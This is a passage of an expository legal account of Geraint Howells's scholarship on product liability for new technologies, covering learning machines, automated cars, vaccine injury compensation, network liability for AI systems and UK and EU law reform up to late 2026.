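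He took the same approach to smart contracts, which, much like a vending machine, carry out a transaction automatically when a programmed condition is met. A court can still award damages if the terms were unfair, and he thought a trader who writes terms in code should have to give the consumer a readable version. He was more sceptical of proposals to personalise consumer law, under which a shopper might accept a shorter cooling-off period in exchange for a lower price. He had argued in 2005 that people misjudge even serious risks to their health, so he doubted that they could put a sensible price on a legal right.

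Howells's main exception was platforms. Some set prices and standards, take the payment and handle complaints, and he thought this might justify new duties, possibly including liability for the suppliers they host. Platforms would prefer to be treated like the landlord of a shopping centre, who is not liable for what the shops sell. British law already made credit card companies share liability with sellers, and package travel organisers were liable for the businesses they brought together. A milder rule would make platforms liable unless they prominently said otherwise.

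In the 3D-printing paper, Howells and colleagues put consumer protection above loyalty to legal tradition, and noted that people might associate this with regulatory instrumentalism. His preference for coherentism was therefore practical, and he would keep the existing principles only as long as they protected consumers.

### Machines that learn

Self-learning machines are a harder test of his claim that existing law can cope. Under the 1985 Directive, courts judge a product's safety as of the time the producer put it into circulation. A manufacturer could argue that a robot was safe at that time and became dangerous only because of what it learned later.

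Howells answered that the defect was present from the start, in the robot's potential to develop risky behaviour. The manufacturer chose to use artificial intelligence and knew it might behave unpredictably. He compared this to releasing a substance without knowing how it will react. A careful designer could limit what the machine learns to do, let a person intervene or provide a safe fallback. This does not make every learning machine defective, since the claimant must still prove a defect.

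He thought the development risks defence should fail for a related reason. The manufacturer may not have foreseen the particular mistake, but it knew the machine could make mistakes and sold it anyway, so it should bear the cost, which it can insure against. Burton had reasoned similarly about infected blood. Howells (1999) had also used the argument in a simpler case, in *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability*. He concluded that the defence would not protect producers from claims over products supplied in the previous ten years, because people knew of the date problem by 1990.

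It is unclear how precisely a producer must know the risk. The millennium bug was a specific fault that programmers could look for. The risk that a machine may learn something dangerous is much vaguer, like the risk that a new medicine may have an undiscovered side effect, which every drug company knows about. If such general knowledge is enough, the defence will hardly ever succeed. Critics of the defence might welcome that, but the governments that insisted on including it presumably expected it to have some use. Howells acknowledged that his readings of the directive might be too optimistic, and said this could explain why consumer groups wanted reform while businesses were content to wait.

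Liability for accidents involving automated cars depends largely on how far the driver remains in charge. When a car only helps with parking or emergency braking, the driver will often still be responsible, as a pilot is when using autopilot. If the braking system fails, the manufacturer may be liable, as it would be for any other faulty part. The manufacturer's publicity also matters, because a driver told to keep watching the road is entitled to expect less of the car than one told to relax.

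If a car were fully automated, the manufacturer would be the natural defendant. Howells suggested that such a car should be at least as safe as one with a human driver, and perhaps safer, since manufacturers promote automation as a way to reduce accidents. His argument about robots would apply if the car learned to behave dangerously after sale. He was more lenient about a car that must choose between two victims. He thought the most anyone could expect was a reasonable choice made in advance, and that a manufacturer that followed publicly agreed rules might deserve protection from criticism.

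He also doubted that product liability was the best way to compensate people for road accidents. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim first and then lets it claim against the manufacturer. Howells thought a no-fault scheme might eventually replace arguments about defects.

### Whether liability deters innovation

Some economists and technology companies object that strict liability will discourage people from developing software. In *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a 2023 paper for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Bauer and Sisto made a detailed case against the EU's proposed reform. They argued that stand-alone software cannot physically hurt anyone, that developers can often fix bugs remotely, and that a developer may have no control over how another firm uses its code. They also argued that insurers would struggle to price the risk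 of a general-purpose program, that small firms would find cover hardest to afford, and that some businesses might leave the EU.

For evidence, Bauer and Sisto used the Commission's rough estimates, in which the whole package of changes raised software developers' liability premiums by 25 per cent on average. An increase of that size on a small premium would not drive many firms out of business. They also found that legal uncertainty reduced output, most strongly in industries that rely on digital technology. They had no data on how strict each country's product liability law was, so they used broad indices of regulatory quality. Their result suggests that poor regulation harms technology companies, but it does not show that strict liability does.

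ECIPE cited more direct evidence from the United States, where one study found that restricting product liability had increased employment, production and the number of businesses. A second study, on medicines, found that liability sometimes raised prices or led firms to withdraw products. Neither finding may apply to Europe, because damages awards and class actions work differently in the United States.

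Howells and his co-authors had given their answer four years before the ECIPE paper, pointing out that biotechnology companies and other innovators had asked for exemptions from product liability, had not received them and had prospered anyway. They added that internet shopping kept growing after the law gave online buyers a right to cancel. They thought legislators should want very strong evidence before lowering standards for a new industry. Howells had argued earlier that consumer protection helps business by building trust, and here he applied that argument to innovators.

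This evidence also has weaknesses. An industry's success does not show which other products it would have launched under a lighter law. Drug companies in most of Europe also had the development risks defence, which Howells wanted to deny to the makers of learning machines, so their experience only partly tests his proposal. For 3D printing, the three authors relied on a survey by Sculpteo, a company in that business, and reported that 62 per cent of consumer goods involved the technology, which cannot be true of consumer goods in general.

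The two sides were closer on dangerous software than their language suggests. Bauer and Sisto would have accepted strict liability for critical applications that can seriously harm consumers, and Howells and his co-authors had limited their 2017 proposal to software whose defects can cause material harm. The Commission estimated that, before any other reform, covering safety-relevant software would raise premiums by 10 per cent on average, and covering all stand-alone software would raise them by 15 per cent. The everyday programs that Bauer and Sisto most wanted to exclude therefore accounted for about a third of the larger increase.

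## Galway and liability for artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2026

The Covid-19 pandemic began during Howells's second period at Manchester and raised a question he had studied for decades: who should pay when a useful medical product injures a few of the people who receive it? He and his colleagues wanted a compensation scheme so that people injured by vaccines would not have to sue. After moving to Galway in 2021, he looked at similar alternatives to lawsuits for people harmed by artificial intelligence.

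### Compensation for vaccine injuries

In spring 2020 manufacturers were rushing to design ventilators, and people with 3D printers were making masks. In *Products in a Pandemic* (Fairgrieve, Feldschreiber and colleagues, 2020), Howells and three co-authors considered whether the emergency would excuse these producers from liability under the 1985 Directive. They concluded that an emergency was not in itself a defence, though it might affect how much safety people could expect. A producer could lower expectations with a specific warning, for example that a ventilator had not gone through a particular test, but could not expect leniency because rushed production had led to more faulty masks. The development risks defence would not help a firm that skipped an established test either.

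The United States had exempted many Covid-19 products from ordinary liability. The four thought Europeans would not accept this, and pointed out that the victim bears the cost of an injury when the producer is exempt. They were also wary of government promises to cover manufacturers' losses, which vaccine makers had obtained on very generous terms in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. They preferred a no-fault scheme, which pays for injuries without proof of carelessness or a defect.

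Fairgrieve, Holm, Howells and colleagues (2020) set out such a scheme for Britain that November in *COVID-19 vaccines*. They argued mainly that people would be more willing to accept the vaccine if they knew a scheme would compensate them for any serious harm. They also appealed to fairness, since young people would be taking the vaccine largely to protect others, and the few who suffered serious side effects would be harmed for the public's benefit. They would also be accepting the risk with less information than patients usually have, as the University of Oxford's *Covid-19 NFCS Policy Briefing* (2026) later noted.

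A lawsuit would be a poor remedy for patients harmed by a vaccine. They would have to prove that the vaccine was defective, and the courts had not settled how far a vaccine's benefits count against its risks. They would also have to prove that it caused their illness. Britain had run a no-fault scheme since 1979, but it paid at most £120,000, and more than 65 per cent of claims failed on causation. The proposed scheme would presume causation if doctors had linked the vaccine to the patient's type of illness and the timing fitted. Awards would be close to court damages, and patients would keep the right to sue.

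The government extended the 1979 scheme instead. The group criticised this decision in a letter to *The Times* in December 2020 and restated its case in a Lancet journal two months later, according to *Emergency Products and COVID-19*, a project page of Fairgrieve's institute, BIICL. The group based its argument about public acceptance on episodes such as the Cutter incident of 1955, when a faulty polio vaccine caused 200 cases of paralysis in the United States. This argument had weaker support than the group's argument from fairness, because such episodes show that injuries damage trust but not that a compensation scheme restores it.

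### When several firms supply one system

Someone injured by a connected device may not know which firm to blame. Suppose a family buys a boiler from one company and controls it with another company's app, which relies on temperature data from a third. The boiler overheats and scalds a child. The boiler maker blames the app, the app developer blames the data, and the data company says it never offered its data for controlling boilers.

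The law usually deals with such disputes one link at a time. The buyer claims against the shop, and the shop claims against its supplier. Outside contract, the injured person has to identify a wrongdoer or the producer of a defective product. Howells and Twigg-Flesner (2022), in *Interconnectivity and Liability*, called this linear liability and argued that it was no longer adequate when artificial intelligence is combined with the Internet of Things (everyday devices that exchange data online). In the boiler case, the family has no contract with the data company. Each part may also have worked as its maker intended, so the danger came only from the combination.

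The firms may also stay involved long after the sale. In *Consumers and AI*, an essay for his university written while the chapter was awaiting publication, Howells described the new duties to update software as a remarkable innovation because they can bind a business for years after the contract. The fault in the boiler system might therefore come from an update created after the family bought the system.

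In the essay, Howells was fairly confident that the legal system could find suitable liability rules, some of which already existed. He was more worried about access to justice. A consumer would still have to find out whether the device maker, the developer or the data supplier was responsible. For a modest injury, the expert reports could easily cost more than the claim was worth.

Network liability would let the consumer sue any business in the chain and leave the businesses to divide the cost among themselves. The family could sue the boiler maker, which would pay in full and then claim from the other two. The firms could agree their shares in advance by contract. Otherwise a court could divide the loss according to each firm's responsibility, as English courts already do when several defendants are liable for the same damage. The companies, which have engineers and insurers, would still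 have the technical argument, but with each other rather than with the family.

Network liability goes further than the existing rule on components. Under the 1985 Directive, the maker of a defective part and the maker of the defective finished product are both liable for the whole loss. If the app came inside the boiler, Howells thought the boiler maker was already responsible for it. Network liability would help most when consumers combine products they have bought separately, because the family could recover its loss without first showing whose product was defective.

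The essay also described the simpler solution of making one party a "convenient insurer", as Britain's 2018 Act does with the motor insurers of automated cars. Howells assumed that manufacturers would accept the cost when the car was at fault, because otherwise their cars would be too expensive to insure. The rule works because motor insurance is compulsory. Nobody has to insure a heating app, so legislators who wanted to copy the rule would first have to create the insurance.

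### Doubts about existing law

In 2019 Howells expected the principles of consumer law to survive new technology with little change. He was less certain in *AI and Consumers*, his introduction to a 2024 Cambridge collection he edited with Larry DiMatteo and Cristina Poncibò. He admitted he had been keen to host the related conference in Galway because he knew so little about the technology, and he joked about his "imposter status paranoia". He still defended established consumer rights and thought artificial intelligence made them more necessary, but he now accepted that the future might require "at least some changes".

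He counted at least a dozen uncertainties in the book's chapters, beginning with what artificial intelligence is. One affects his own argument from 2019, when his best example of adapting old principles was the EU directive on digital content. The directive judges software partly by objective standards, which a court may be unable to apply if nobody can tell what choices a developer made. Howells hoped that industry standards and codes would eventually show what people can expect of these systems, but he added that writing them would need careful supervision.

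He also left open whether a compensation fund should replace private lawsuits and whether the law should cover psychological harm. He warned that early regulation could obstruct innovation, and suggested that courts might find sensible answers with the tools they have. He added that "time may not be on our side" and that the public, as well as technology experts, should help decide what standards to expect. Much of this reports the contributors' doubts rather than a new theory of his own. His confidence had changed more than his aims, and network liability, which he had supported two years earlier, departed further from tradition than anything in the introduction.

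### A missed tumour

Howells returned to firm proposals with James Devenney, a law professor at the University of Reading. Devenney and Howells (2025), in *Developing product liability networks for AI systems in the medical context*, compared negligence, the existing product liability rules, the 2024 Directive and a proposed EU regime of strict liability for high-risk artificial intelligence. They preferred strict liability for all products and urged legislators to consider network liability or an "even more ambitious insurance-based solution".

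One example shows the differences. A hospital in Birmingham subscribes to an online program that reads chest scans. The developer adapted a general model from a second company and trained it on images from a third. Few of the images came from the older type of scanner the hospital uses, and the program reads that scanner's images badly. It reports a patient's scan as clear, and a radiologist agrees. A year later the patient has advanced lung cancer.

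In negligence, the patient would probably sue the hospital first. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. The test still applies when doctors use artificial intelligence, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an article on guidance from an expert group on English law and technology. An NHS trust also has a non-delegable duty, so it remains responsible for a patient's care even if it gives part of the work to someone else. But if competent radiologists generally rely on such programs in the same way, the patient may find that nobody was careless. The program cannot be negligent because it has no legal personality, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* explains. The patient could sue the developer for poor testing, but the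 developer holds most of the evidence.

Doctors fear the opposite result. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports that the Medical Protection Society has warned that clinicians could bear all the liability for a defective system, because the law does not clearly treat such systems as products. The society represents clinicians and has an interest in shifting the cost to others. Its point about the law is sound, however, since a patient with no claim against the developer has a strong reason to look for a mistake by the radiologist.

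Even under strict liability, the patient must also prove that the error made a difference. Suppose people with a tumour of that size have a 40 per cent chance of cure if treated at once. An English court would ordinarily conclude that this patient would probably not have been cured anyway, and would award nothing for the lost chance.

Under the 1985 rules, the patient would first have to show that the program is a product. According to SCL, the expert group concluded that strict liability typically applies to artificial intelligence only when it is part of a tangible product. The patient could therefore sue the manufacturer if the program were built into the scanner, but would probably have no such claim if it were supplied through an online subscription. Howells and his co-authors had argued for a wider reading of "product" in 2017. Even on their reading, a developer could argue that its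 program only informs a radiologist, who makes the decision.

If the program did count as a product, the missed tumour would not prove a defect, since every method of reading scans misses some tumours. The patient's best argument would be that the program performed much worse on the hospital's scanner than anyone was entitled to expect. The developer might answer that it had warned the hospital. English judges have disagreed about such warnings. Burton refused to treat a doctor's knowledge of a risk as the patient's own, but Hickinbottom considered the doctor's involvement relevant. The development risks defence would probably fail, because an ordinary test on the older scanner would have revealed the problem.

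The 2024 Directive would give the patient a stronger claim if the hospital were in Galway and the program had gone on the market after the new rules took effect. The program would clearly count as a product. A court could order the developer to disclose documents and, in some cases where proof is too difficult, presume a defect or a causal link, though the developer could try to rebut that presumption. The Directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, which Howells had tried to fit into the old law. The company that built the general model might be liable if its model was a defective component. The claim against the image company would be weaker, because the Directive does not treat information itself as a product.

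Under network liability, the patient could sue whichever business was easiest to reach. According to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025), liability might have to be divided among the healthcare provider, the device manufacturer, the developer and the supplier of training data. The patient would no longer need to show whether the fault lay in the general model, the images or the developer's adaptation, but would presumably still need to show that the system as a whole was unsafe and that an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

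An insurance scheme could go further and pay without a finding against any firm. Deciding which patients qualify would be difficult because the cancer, unlike a vaccine injury, was there before the scan. The scheme could pay everyone whose tumour the program missed, which would be expensive, or only those whose tumour a good system should have found, which would bring back much of the argument about defects. Britain's vaccine scheme also shows that most claims can fail on causation even when nobody has to prove fault. Unlike changing the defendant, a scheme that paid something for a lost chance would help the patient with a 40 per cent prospect of cure.

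The example supports Devenney and Howells's preference for strict liability across all products. Under a special regime for high-risk systems, the patient's rights would depend on how a regulator classified the program, and a person injured by an ordinary app might have to prove negligence. Howells had noted in 2024 that protection confined to high-risk systems excludes other uses. He and Twigg-Flesner had also argued that a new technology should not be held to a lower standard of liability than an old one. A single strict liability rule avoids both problems. The counter-argument is that hospitals may lose useful programs if liability makes the programs too expensive, and a program that misses some tumours may still find more than a tired radiologist does.

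### The limits of the network

Network liability needs a limit on who is liable. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* lists model developers, firms that prepare data, specialists who adapt models, software integrators and end users among those who may contribute to a system. A rule that covered all of them might reach a volunteer who wrote a few lines of free code, or the company that rents out the servers. Legislators could limit the network to businesses that knowingly supply a part for the system in return for payment. That would exclude the volunteer, but it would leave a gap in liability if a free component caused the harm.

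It is also debatable whether the hospital is a producer. Product liability law would not ordinarily treat it as one, because it uses the program but did not make it. It might become a producer if it trained its own system. The European Court has held a hospital liable as the manufacturer of a fluid it had made to flush a kidney before a transplant, although the patient paid nothing for the treatment.

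Minor contributors could face large claims. Suppose the image company earned £5,000 from the program and the patient's loss is £500,000. If the developer is insolvent and the general model came from a company abroad, the patient might sue the image company for the full amount. The image company could seek contributions from the others, but it would recover little from the insolvent developer. A cap based on each firm's earnings would protect the image company but would leave some patients with less than full compensation.

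The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often weaker and less able to prevent harm. If network liability let the firms divide the costs entirely by contract, the patient would be compensated, but the hospital or the smallest supplier might end up paying. To encourage safer design, the rule would need to restrict contract terms that shift liability in this way.

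Insurance would also be costly to arrange, because each firm would need cover for a loss that another firm might have caused. Several insurers would charge for the same risk, and some of the premiums would pay for disputes between them. The premium estimates in the debate over the EU's reform cannot be used to answer this objection, because they concerned wider product liability rather than a network rule. The American tort scholar Mark Geistfeld makes a related objection in an abstract that LexBlog reproduces. He argues that the usual theory favours strict liability for businesses that sell artificial intelligence partly because of what it leaves out, and he treats insurability as part of the problem.

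For medical systems, it may be simpler to make the hospital strictly liable and let it recover the money from its suppliers. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* argues for this on the grounds that healthcare institutions already bear the risk of their employees' mistakes and are better able to insure. The patient knows which hospital to sue, and only one organisation needs insurance for the whole loss. This is close to Howells's idea of a convenient insurer, and it would give the patient most of the benefits of network liability. Network liability has a stronger case in the home, where the family has no such institution to sue and must claim against the firms involved with the boiler.

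### The law in December 2026

EU member states must implement the 2024 Directive by 9 December 2026. It will apply only to products that reach the market after that date, as Weightmans notes in *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, so courts will be using the 1985 rules for years. The Directive expressly covers software, as Howells had long wanted. It also allows several firms to be held liable for the same damage, but each must fall within a listed category, such as the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component, rather than merely belong to the same network.

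The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have kept liability based on fault while making fault-based claims easier to prove. The withdrawal matters less to someone who prefers strict liability, as Devenney and Howells do, than to a patient whose best claim is against a hospital that misused an AI program.

Britain no longer has to follow the EU, and Devenney and Howells described it as "hamstrung by Brexit" and without a real vision for consumer law. Northern Ireland is an exception and will implement the 2024 Directive by the same deadline, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. A patient in Belfast could then have a product liability claim over an online diagnostic program, while a patient in Birmingham probably would not.

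The Law Commission considered a project on product liability and new technology in 2021 but decided that the time was not right. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included the definition of "product" in the present review, including whether it should cover software in intangible form. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes to treat software and artificial intelligence systems as products, however they are supplied. Online marketplaces would join the list of businesses that may be liable, which is close to the exception Howells made for platforms in 2019. The Commission also proposes compensation for psychiatric harm and lost data, and a presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional problems of evidence.

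On these points the Law Commission has moved a long way towards the strict liability that Devenney and Howells prefer. It would keep the existing defences, with changes for digital products, so the dispute over development risks would continue. Its key proposals include neither network liability nor an insurance scheme. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Until it does, the patient in Birmingham will have to rely mainly on negligence.
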